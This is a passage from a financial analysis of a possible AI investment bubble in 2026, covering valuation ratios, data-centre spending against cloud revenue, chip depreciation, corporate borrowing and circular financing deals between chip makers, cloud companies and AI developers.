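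- **Uncertainty.** Nobody knows which business model will work or which companies will end up with the profits, so no one can prove an optimist wrong.
- **Pure plays.** Investors can buy shares in companies whose value depends almost wholly on the technology. In the 1920s the Radio Corporation of America served this purpose, and its shares lost more than 95% of their value between 1929 and 1932.
- **Novice investors.** People with little experience can easily buy in.
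- **A unifying story.** A simple account of the future leads many investors to the same belief at the same time.

Goldfarb gave AI 8 out of 8 on his bubble scale for Wired magazine in October 2025. His score for pure plays was generous at the time, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private and Nvidia also sold chips for other purposes. Anthropic became a much clearer example of a pure play when it listed a year later.

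The perfect score for the story is easier to dispute. A Barclays strategist quoted by Ren and Reinicke describes "complete excitement about the internet revolutionizing everything" in the late 1990s. AI investors, by contrast, have been arguing about a bubble for years. More than 12,000 news stories mentioned an "AI bubble" in November 2025, about as many as in the previous ten months combined. Widespread doubt does not prevent a crash, but it means the belief is less widely shared than a perfect score would require.

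The checklist helps explain why lasers never had a mania, and its great advantage over the ratios is that it does not depend on earnings. But each item calls for a judgement, and the two authors chose the four conditions knowing how all 58 cases had ended. A perfect score also does not show when prices will fall. The Nasdaq 100 kept setting records for another year after Goldfarb gave his perfect score.

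### When the earnings depend on the boom

John Higgins of Capital Economics describes two kinds of bubble that price-earnings ratios often don't distinguish. In a stock bubble, investors pay too much for each dollar of profit, while in a fundamental bubble, the profits themselves are too high to last. In the first half of 2026, The Next Web reported his view that the stock bubble might already be deflating while the fundamental one was still growing, since Nasdaq 100 earnings had risen 19% in a year.

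The price-to-earnings ratio and earnings can fall separately. Suppose a share earns $4 and trades at 25 times earnings, or $100. If the ratio falls to 15 while profit rises to $5, the price drops to $75. This is broadly what happened to Nvidia in the autumn of 2026, when its profits kept growing but its share price fell. If profit then drops to $2 and the ratio stays at 15, the price falls to $30, and someone who bought at $75 because 15 times earnings seemed cheap has lost 60%.

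Price-to-earnings ratios are most reassuring in a fundamental bubble, because the boom inflates earnings. In the summer of 2005, shares in American housebuilders traded at roughly eight to ten times earnings, which looked cheap compared with almost anything else on the market. Those earnings came from the housing boom. When it ended, the housebuilders' profits turned into losses and their shares lost more than three quarters of their value.

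Nvidia is exposed in the same way, because its margins are so high. Suppose it sells chips for 100 that cost 25 to make and spends another 10 on research and other costs, leaving a profit of 65. If competition cuts its prices by a third and it sells the same number of chips, revenue falls to 67 and profit to 32. A share price of 15 times the old profit is about 30 times the new one. If customers also buy 40% fewer chips, profit falls to 15 and the ratio rises to 65. Nvidia's forward ratio may be low because of this risk. Among the eight companies that Phillips compared on 20 November, only Micron had a lower one, and its industry is known for swinging between very large profits and heavy losses.

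Shiller's ten-year average is a partial remedy. On 20 November, Nvidia's shares cost 15 times its profit over the last year but, by a rough calculation from its annual accounts, more than 70 times its average annual profit over ten years. Which ratio is the better guide depends on whether the past two years' profits are a new normal or a peak, and neither ratio can show that.

Earnings across the whole market also depend on the AI boom. Euronews (2025) reported that AI-related companies had produced about 80% of the growth in S&P 500 earnings since November 2022. Much of that profit comes from selling equipment and computing power to other companies in the boom, so it could fall if they spend less. An ordinary price-earnings ratio for the index doesn't adjust for this. CAPE is less affected because it averages earnings over ten years, six of which came before ChatGPT.

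A further fall in share prices would not settle the question, because of Fama's objection that investors might simply have started to demand a higher return. Profits would be much better evidence. An investor who paid $243 for Nvidia in October 2026 and wants 10% a year needs it to earn about $19.60 a share in 2031, if the shares trade at 20 times earnings by then. Analysts already forecast more than $16 for the year to January 2028, so the investor needs those forecasts to be right and the profits to last for three more years, but needs little further growth. The most telling evidence will come from the first year in which the hyperscalers stop raising their capital expenditure. The October price was defensible if Nvidia's profits hold up that year, but too high, even at a ratio of 15, if they collapse.

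## Will AI revenue cover the spending?

Nvidia's profits can last only if its customers keep buying chips, and they cannot keep buying for long unless the computing brings in more than it costs. The four largest buyers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or about $108 billion a year at that pace. A data centre earns money for years after its owner pays for it, so it is unfair to the builders to treat the gap between two such figures as a shortfall, as sceptics often do. The comparison becomes fairer if the owners have to spend as much again every year.

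### Cahn's $600 billion question

The best-known early attempt at a proper calculation is Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*, which David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm, published in June 2024. He started from the yearly rate at which Nvidia expected to sell chips and doubled it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre over its life. He then doubled the result again, so that a company renting the computing could keep a gross margin of 50%. His total implies chip sales of about $150 billion:

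$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

Cahn compared this with a deliberately generous guess at AI sales. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, $5 billion each for six other companies, and some revenue from a few more. That left a gap of about $500 billion, up from $125 billion in his first version nine months earlier. OpenAI's revenue was then running at $3.4 billion a year.

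The method is useful because it starts from what end customers must pay. But its target is too low in that it leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and allows no profit for the cloud company in the middle. It also leaves out computing that companies use in their own products, which makes the target too high. Most importantly, the $600 billion is the revenue that one year's chips must earn over their working life. It equals a yearly target only if purchases stay at the same level for as long as the chips last.

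Cahn expected investors to bear the losses and start-ups to gain from cheap computing, an outcome that would suit Sequoia better than most because it invests in start-ups. He argued that data centres differed from railways because the owner of a line between two cities has some power over prices, whereas computing was becoming a commodity that customers rent by the hour. In the same piece he said the chip shortage of late 2023 had almost ended. It came back, and by autumn 2026 the big cloud companies were short of capacity again.

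Cahn's later forecast was more accurate. *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) predicted delays in building data centres and faster adoption by users, and both happened. By 2026 his question had become a "$3 trillion question", according to StrictlyVC's *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo*. With the same two doublings, that implies Nvidia sales of about $750 billion a year.

### The calculation for 2026

If the whole $730 billion went on equipment, it would cost $146 billion a year over a five-year life or $243 billion a year over a three-year life. If that cost took up half of revenue, leaving the other half for electricity, staff, interest, tax and profit, the owners would need annual sales of $292 billion with five-year equipment or $487 billion with three-year equipment.

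Both figures are too high, because buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at about 80% of a data centre's cost, and Alphabet has told investors that servers take about 60% of its infrastructure spending. The second row below assumes that chips and other gear make up 70% of the cost and that the rest lasts 25 years. The third row also assumes that the owners use a third of the capacity for their own products, so outside customers have to pay for only two thirds.

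| Assumption | Yearly cost, five-year chips | Sales needed | Yearly cost, three-year chips | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment | $146 billion | $292 billion | $243 billion | $487 billion |
| 30% buildings and power | $111 billion | $222 billion | $179 billion | $358 billion |
| A third used in-house | $74 billion | $148 billion | $119 billion | $239 billion |

The one-third share is a guess. Meta accounts for about a fifth of the $730 billion and sells hardly any computing, so the share is probably at least a fifth. If it were exactly a fifth, the last row would be 20% higher.

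The table covers only one year's purchases, but the owners must also cover the cost of equipment they bought earlier. The four companies' capital expenditure since 2022 totals about $1.7 trillion. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, if chips last five years, outside customers would have to pay $343 billion a year for everything in place at the end of 2026. If chips last three years, they would have to pay $459 billion. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, those figures rise to $517 billion and $709 billion.

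Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold cloud services at a rate of about $440 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That is enough under the five-year assumption and slightly too little under the three-year one. Cloud sales would have to grow 18% by the end of 2027 to reach the first 2027 target and 61% to reach the second. They grew about 56% over the past year.

The result is more favorable than Cahn's, partly because it counts all cloud revenue, including ordinary data storage and website hosting that has little to do with AI, though it also counts all capital expenditure, even Amazon's warehouses. Comparisons that use only AI revenue look far worse, but some of them overstate the gap. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares direct AI revenue of $40–60 billion in 2025 with $300 billion of AI spending and gets a coverage ratio of about 0.15. Spread over five years, $300 billion of equipment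 costs $60 billion a year. Revenue came close to covering that, but left nothing for electricity, staff or profit.

### What the cloud companies sold

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over a year | Extra revenue compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $12.9 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | about $33.2 billion | 48% | $10.8 billion |
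| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $15.6 billion |

The three businesses are adding about $39 billion a quarter, and they are profitable. AWS had an operating profit of $17.8 billion and Google Cloud $11.1 billion, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. These profits depend on the companies' assumptions about how long their equipment lasts. Part of Google's growth also came from selling its own chips outright, which brings in money once rather than every quarter as rent does.

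Large corporate customers spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as they had a year earlier, while the amount of text the service handled rose about seventeenfold. The two figures do not cover exactly the same customers, but they suggest that the price of a given amount of AI work is falling fast. Falling prices ruined the owners of fibre networks, but spending on Bedrock has risen because usage has grown even faster than prices have dropped.

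The return on computing that companies use themselves is harder to find in their accounts. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, and the company credits AI with making its advertisements more effective. Its operating profit, excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge, rose only about 11%. Google's search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports fears that AI is taking sales from that business. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published these results, the worst day in its history. If AI mainly protects sales that Google already had, the spending may still be necessary, but it will bring in little new revenue to cover its cost.

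### How much of it depends on AI developers

Some of the clouds' revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies do not publish how much, but the developers' spending allows a rough estimate. OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025, Cape Fear Advisors reports, and computing made up about half of Anthropic's operating expenses in the second quarter of 2026. Excluding pay in shares, the two developers spent about $35 billion in the third quarter. If half of that went to the three large clouds, it made up about 16% of their revenue. The true share is probably lower, since both developers also rent from other suppliers. The two developers must account for a larger share of the clouds' revenue growth than of their revenue, because they were spending much less a year earlier.

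Only part of this money comes from investors. Anthropic's customers paid for all of its adjusted costs in the third quarter. OpenAI's customers paid for slightly less than half, so on the same assumption investors covered about $5 billion of the computing it would have rented from the large clouds, or about 5% of the three clouds' sales. Smaller start-ups that depend on investors would add somewhat to that share. The clouds' current revenue would therefore hold up fairly well if funding became scarce.

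Future revenue is much more exposed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's commercial backlog, the contracted sales it has not yet delivered, reached $677 billion in September 2026, up about $285 billion from a year earlier. OpenAI had promised in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Anthropic now owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Together, those two commitments are about as large as the whole increase. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of the backlog.

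Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments fall due only as the cloud providers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

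### Anthropic and OpenAI's sales

Anthropic's recent accounts are the best evidence that a model developer can earn more than its computing costs. According to Tully, it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2.08 in revenue for each dollar spent. Its small operating loss in the third quarter came mainly from expensive short-notice computing rather than weak demand.

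The customers are also spending more. More than 11,900 of them had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had paid more than $10 million, Rijo reports. The prospectus put net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Few businesses have come near that figure. It cannot last, because the customers' spending started from a low base, and it does not measure whether they earned anything from what they bought.

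OpenAI has sold AI for longer but is in a weaker position. It told investors that third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that the loss for each dollar of sales fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. The $10.9 billion loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which is why other reports put the quarter's loss at $13.5 billion.

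OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below its own target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The disappointing new model is at least part of the reason. OpenAI replies that its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales are growing quickly. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, and Anthropic's growth had also slowed in the summer.

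Annualised revenue can mislead in both directions. If OpenAI's sales stay at an annual rate of $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, it will take in $12.5 billion and can report growth of 25%, despite flat sales during the quarter. In September investors were using a figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that they had raised the company's number to match Anthropic's method, which counts sales through cloud partners. When the *Financial Times* reported the lower figure on 8 October, shares in companies that sell AI computing fell by between 3% and 8%, although OpenAI's business had not changed that day.

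OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion of its cash in 2026. It has about $130 billion, enough to last almost three years at this rate without new funding. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue covered about three quarters of their adjusted costs. That is much better than in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue covered less than 40% of its costs. Almost all the improvement has come from Anthropic.

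### How long chips keep earning

The five-year and three-year columns differ by more than $100 billion a year, so much of the argument depends on how quickly chips lose their value. Companies choose the assumed life of their servers, within what their auditors accept. Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened theirs to six years in 2022 and 2023. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon moved to six years in 2024 but returned some of its servers to five a year later, citing the faster pace of AI development.

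Overestimating how long chips will last only postpones their cost. If a company spreads the cost of $10 billion of chips over six years and they become worthless after three, it has to record the remaining $5 billion as a loss at once. Michael Burry thinks the chips last two to three years. In November 2025 he estimated that by 2028 Meta would be overstating its profits by about 21% and Oracle by about 27%.

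Google and CoreWeave, like Nvidia, answered Burry by pointing to old chips that still work. A Google executive said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips were running at full capacity. CoreWeave reported that when one customer's contract ended, it rented the same chips out again for about 95% of the original price. All three companies benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time, but their claims are about chips already in use, and Burry has not shown that they are false.

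His better point is that a chip can be heavily used and still lose money. Suppose a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, customers rent it 80% of the time, and electricity and upkeep cost $4,000 a year.

| Rent per hour | Yearly income after running costs | Years to recover the price |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $24,000 | 1.7 |
| $2 | $10,000 | 4 |
| $1 | $3,000 | 13 |

The chip is equally busy in all three rows. Rents for the H100, the Nvidia chip used to train many 2023 and 2024 models, fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 in 2025. Better chips push down rents for older ones. Cahn noted in 2024 that Nvidia's next chip would do 2.5 times the work for 25% more money, halving the cost per unit of work, so owners of older chips would have to halve their rents to compete.

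Chip rents recovered somewhat in early 2026 as computing became scarce. The prices Anthropic paid for short-notice capacity are consistent with that scarcity, since a buyer in a hurry takes whatever chips are free. A shortage raises estimates of chip life because even poor machines find customers. The 2023 shortage lasted about a year, and judging chip life from the rents of late 2026 assumes that this one will last much longer.

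### Busy data centres and dark fibre

The clearest difference from 2001, when most US fibre was unused, is that customers are using what the companies have built. In October 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and all three large clouds were short of capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*. The nearest equivalent to the unused fibre has been chips without electricity. Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because too few buildings had power. Customers wanted to use those chips, but they were ageing in a warehouse, and chips age much faster than fibre in the ground.

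Full data centres show that customers want AI at today's prices, but investors still cover part of the cost. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for free. To cover its adjusted costs in the third quarter, OpenAI would have had to charge about twice as much, and some customers would have left.

A shortage can also turn into a glut while demand is still growing, as telecom traffic was in 2000. Suppose customers want 110 units of computing and cloud companies have 100. If demand grows 56% a year, as cloud sales did, and capacity grows 80%, close to the recent growth of capital expenditure, customers will want 172 units after one year and the companies will have 180. After two years customers will want 268 units and the companies will have 324, leaving a sixth of the machines idle. The glut may come later than in this example, because capacity grows more slowly than spending at first.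 Buildings take time, and suppliers have raised prices.

### What businesses get for their money

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it earns or saves them more than it costs. The most famous evidence that it does not is *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Project NANDA, a research group at the MIT Media Lab, published in the summer of 2025. Its main finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Technology shares fell that August, and many newspapers cited the report as a reason.

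The evidence behind the 95% figure is thin. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey answers from executives at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. In their data, 60% of organisations had looked at specialised AI tools, 20% had tried one, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never tried a tool. Of those that tried one, a quarter succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software. Far more organisations, about 40%, successfully adopted general chatbots. The report also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies used their own AI accounts for work, and any benefit from that would not appear in a company's project budget. Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, which is close to what the report recommended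 companies buy.

Larger surveys give less dramatic answers, but they conflict with each other.

| Study | Sample | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton, October 2025 | About 800 US business leaders | Three in four report a positive return | Many respondents chose the tools they were judging |
| McKinsey, November 2025 | About 2,000 people in many countries | 39% see some effect on company profit, mostly under 5% | Respondents estimate the effect themselves |
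| *Firm Data on AI*, February 2026 | Almost 6,000 executives in four countries | More than 80% see no effect on jobs or productivity over three years | Covers years when most firms barely used AI |

The last of these has the best sample, drawn from regular surveys meant to represent each country's firms. It is evidence against the view that AI had already transformed business by 2025, but weaker evidence about 2026, when AI agents could do much longer pieces of work. The executives surveyed expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

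Some studies measure work directly instead of relying on opinion. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, with no detectable effect on pay or hours. The first study covers one company and a task that suits AI well, while the second covers ordinary use in many jobs but with tools from 2023 and 2024.

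Small savings can justify an AI subscription but won't bring in the revenue that data centre builders need. If AI saves an employer 3% of the cost of an $80,000-a-year worker, it is worth $2,400 a year. If the employer pays a quarter of that to AI companies, they receive $600, far more than a basic subscription costs. But it would take about 167 million such workers, roughly the whole US labour force, to bring in $100 billion a year. The rest has to come from heavier use, such as agents that write software all day. Anthropic's largest customers already buy that kind of work, but nobody has yet published a good study of what they gain from it.

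### Figures that would settle the point

If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 and the three clouds are selling less than about $500 billion a year by the end of it, sales will be too low to cover the spending even if chips last five years. Sales above about $700 billion a year would be enough even if chips last only three years. Between those levels, the answer depends on how much four- and five-year-old chips rent for, and the first large groups of H100s reach that age in 2027 and 2028. A big loss on old chips, or a decision by Microsoft or Alphabet to shorten the assumed life of its servers, would support Burry, though neither company has an obvious reason to make that change first.

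S&P Global, the credit rating agency, expects the six largest builders as a group to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027 and does not expect their cash flow to recover until about 2029, Yicai reports. Investors who want positive free cash flow as proof may have to wait until then.

No cloud company publishes the most useful number, the growth of its sales to customers other than AI developers. If that growth is strong, the clouds could lose OpenAI as a customer and still rent out most of their machines. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and its prospectus should at least show what it pays each supplier and how much of its computing is used to answer customers rather than train the next model. That split matters because a developer that loses money on training can cut back, but if it loses money on every answer, it needs higher prices or cheaper chips.

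## Borrowing and circular deals: who loses if AI disappoints?

If sales never cover the cost of the chips, the harm to the wider economy depends mainly on whether shareholders or lenders paid for them. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre that turns out to be worth $40. If all the money came from shareholders, they lose $60 and the loss goes no further. If the company borrowed $80 of it, the shareholders lose their $20 and the lenders lose the other $40. Lenders usually work with borrowed money too. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $10 of its own has lost all its own money once it loses 10% of them. Long before that, it will start refusing loans to businesses that have nothing to do with data centres.

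*Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, looks for this pattern in share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years. Recessions after a bubble were deeper, and recoveries slower, when lending had grown fast during the boom. Housing bubbles built on credit did the most damage, while share bubbles with little borrowing behind them often did little. Lending also tends to grow fast in economies with other weaknesses, so the study can't prove that debt alone caused the harm. But it is a good reason to ask how the AI companies are paying for their chips before asking how far their shares might fall.

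### From cash to debt

Until 2025, the hyperscalers could mostly pay for data centres with earnings from their older businesses. The table uses third-quarter figures from Yicai, which notes that the companies calculate free cash flow slightly differently.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Special factors |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | –$33.5 billion | |
| Alphabet | –$9.1 billion | Paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and stocked up on its own chips |
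| Meta | –$2.1 billion | Had +$10.6 billion a year earlier |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Spent about $5 billion less than planned because suppliers were late |

Together the four spent about $26 billion more than they took in. This does not mean the investment has failed, since Amazon also had negative free cash flow in 2021 and 2022, after doubling its warehouse network, and recovered in 2023. But a company in this position has to use up savings, sell shares or borrow, and the hyperscalers have mostly borrowed.

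Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) figure reported in Stan (2026), *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. The Bank of England estimates their share at about 8%, or more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve's estimate is higher, at 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, because it excludes bonds issued by banks and counts every company that borrows for advanced computing. By October, these companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt in 2026, about five times the total for 2023.

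The strongest companies can easily afford their debt. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects the seven largest AI firms to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year. At 5.5% a year, the interest would be $44 billion. Meta's operations alone brought in $32.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $131 billion a year at that pace. In Minsky's terms, these firms are still hedge borrowers. According to Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, their cash flow limited the need for debt at least until this year, but the Fed expects the pace of investment to pass that of the 1990s telecom boom soon.

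Smaller firms are in a weaker position. Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, carry more debt and earn less. OpenAI's revenue covers only about half of its costs, so it needs new money from investors to meet its commitments to suppliers. This is close to what Minsky called Ponzi finance, though most of what OpenAI owes is payment for future computing rather than loan repayments.

### Promises that do not count as debt

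Much of the borrowing is in other entities' names. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns the rest, so the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. Blue Owl works in private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. The project's bonds had an A+ rating but yielded 6.58%, clearly more than Meta was paying on its own bonds at the time, so investors evidently saw more risk than the rating suggested.

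Meta's first lease on the buildings runs for four years, but the lenders' bonds run for more than twenty, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference up to a limit. For example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the site were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Under American accounting rules, the rent becomes a liability on Meta's balance sheet only when the buildings come into use, and the guarantee may never appear as debt.

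Three central banks tried to add up such promises in November 2026.

| Central bank | Companies | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases that have not started (over $1 trillion); guarantees and contracts that oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the goods (over $2 trillion) | Over $3 trillion |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | The same seven and Anthropic | Commitments off the balance sheet | Over $4 trillion |
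| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees, backup facilities and debt already issued | Slightly over $4 trillion |

The Federal Reserve's figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and the Bank of England's from EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Anthropic's roughly $895 billion of commitments may explain most of the gap between the first two totals. Anthropic owes more than $270 billion of that to Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which makes the ECB's total hard to interpret because the sample includes both Anthropic and the companies that expect its payments as income.

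These totals matter because the companies will owe the same amount even if demand falls. Rating agencies have begun to adjust for this, and S&P Global now adds obligations that "behave like debt" to the hyperscalers' borrowings, according to The DESK. The totals are not forecasts of losses, though. The companies will get chips and buildings for most of the money, and a guarantee costs nothing unless the asset loses value. The Federal Reserve's total also overstates what the payments are worth today, because it does not discount those due years from now.

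In the ECB's bad case, earnings disappoint and the hidden debt gradually moves onto balance sheets. Something similar happened in December 2007, when Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet investment vehicles onto its own books to prevent a fire sale. Meta and Microsoft have far stronger finances than Citigroup had then, and they use what they lease, so the cases are more alike in their accounting than in their danger.

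Lenders to weaker firms often rely on the chips as security. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) objects that nobody has shown that chips hold their value as a toll road or a building does. Suppose a lender advances $70 against $100 of chips and the borrower repays $10 a year. After three years the borrower still owes $40. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, they are then worth $50 and the lender is safe. If they lose it over four years, they are worth $25, and a default would cost the lender $15. The dispute between Michael Burry and the chip owners over depreciation therefore also concerns how safe these loans are.

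### One payment as investment, revenue and market value

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from the supplier. The numbers here are invented and leave out tax and all costs except making the chips.

| Step | What happens | What the chip maker can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays $10 billion for new shares, 5% of a model developer | An investment of $10 billion |
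| 2 | The developer spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make | Revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $7.5 billion |
| 3 | The stock market values the chip maker at 20 times its profit | $150 billion of extra market value |
| 4 | New investors buy a few shares in the developer at twice the price | A gain of $10 billion on its stake |

The first step gives the developer a headline valuation of $200 billion, and the fourth raises it to $400 billion. No customer outside the circle has yet paid for anything. The chip maker has only $2.5 billion less cash, because the $10 billion came back to it. All of this can be legal and properly recorded, provided the shares were worth what the chip maker paid. The third step adds most of the value, and it depends on investors believing that the developer will order as many chips every year.

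Lichtenberg reports that the ECB thinks such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider", because part of the demand comes from the seller's own financing. It also traces some of the "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon to the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic. Such gains can quickly turn into losses. Alphabet's net profit fell about 25% in the third quarter, mainly because shares it held in other companies had lost value, even though its cloud profits were growing.

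If the developer fails, the chip maker writes off a stake it had valued at $20 billion, and in the same year it loses a customer that bought $10 billion of chips. Its profit falls by $7.5 billion a year, and it also loses the $150 billion of market value. If it had sold the same chips to an unrelated company for cash, it would have lost the future orders but no investment.

### The IMF's fourteen deals

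The IMF calls this wrong-way risk. The term comes from derivatives trading, where it describes the risk that the other party to a trade becomes less able to pay just as it owes more. A simple example is buying insurance against a bank's failure from that same bank. In AI, a supplier's investment in a customer loses value just when its expected sales to that customer are in doubt.

For its October 2026 review, the IMF examined 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt, and received $1.4 trillion of purchase commitments in return. The firms that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them received most of the financing and made most of the commitments.

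If the recipients spent all $950 billion on what they had promised to buy, they would cover 68% of those commitments. At least $450 billion would still have to come from customers or new investors. That need for outside money supports the deals' defenders, but as much as two thirds of the demand in these deals could rest on money that the deals supplied. The IMF changed its mind about the danger within six months. In April 2026 it judged that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently", but in October it named an AI correction as one of the three main risks to markets.

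Google's deals with Anthropic show how losses could coincide. *The AI infrastructure financing loop*, a blog post that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a $35 billion loan for chips that Broadcom designs and Anthropic uses in five data centres. Google guarantees Anthropic's lease payments and has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which in turn has promised to buy more than $120 billion of Google's computing. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would owe the lease payments, its stake would lose value, and it would lose the cloud sales. That seems unlikely while Anthropic has $131 billion in hand.

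### Lucent and Nortel

Suppliers last did this on a large scale in the telecom boom, usually with loans instead of shares. At the end of its 2000 financial year, the American equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its yearly sales. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion, about a tenth of its sales. Customers could draw on the money as they built their networks, and some loans covered more than the price of the equipment. The lender's security was often the equipment, which sold for little once several bankrupt companies had put the same machines on the market.

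Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that offered wireless connections to office buildings. When Lucent refused a further advance in the spring of 2001, Winstar missed its interest payments and went bankrupt within weeks, owing Lucent about $700 million. American courts later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar into buying equipment it did not need so that Lucent could meet its quarterly sales targets. Lucent had to return a $188 million repayment it had received shortly before the collapse.

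Lucent lost much more when its customers stopped buying than it did on bad loans. Its yearly sales, leaving out the divisions it spun off, fell from about $29 billion to $12 billion between 2000 and 2002. Even if Lucent had lent every dollar it promised and recovered none, the loss would have been half of that drop in annual sales. Its shares fell from $84 to less than $1. Nortel's sales fell by about two thirds over the same two years, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2009 after an accounting scandal. Vendor financing had kept orders coming from companies that could not afford them, so both suppliers hired staff and bought parts for demand that was about to disappear.

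The IMF's $950 billion figure for AI deals is about 85 times what Lucent and Nortel had promised together, or around 45 times after inflation, although it includes money from lenders who sell nothing to the borrower. Today's suppliers are safer in two ways. More of their money is in shares, and a customer that misses an interest payment defaults, but one that cannot pay a dividend does not. The hyperscalers can also absorb a bad year, whereas Lucent had to borrow heavily to get through 2001. Nvidia's guarantees on its customers' debts, however, are closer to what Lucent did.

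### When the circle is sound

A supplier's stake in its customer can be sensible. Suppose the developer in the invented example earns $5 billion a year from outside customers with its $10 billion of chips and spends $2 billion a year on running costs. Over five years it makes $15 billion after running costs, more than the chips cost, and the supplier's money only covered the time between building and selling. Car makers have similarly lent to their buyers for a century. A chip maker may also judge an AI firm better than a bank would, and it knows who else wants the chips if the firm fails.

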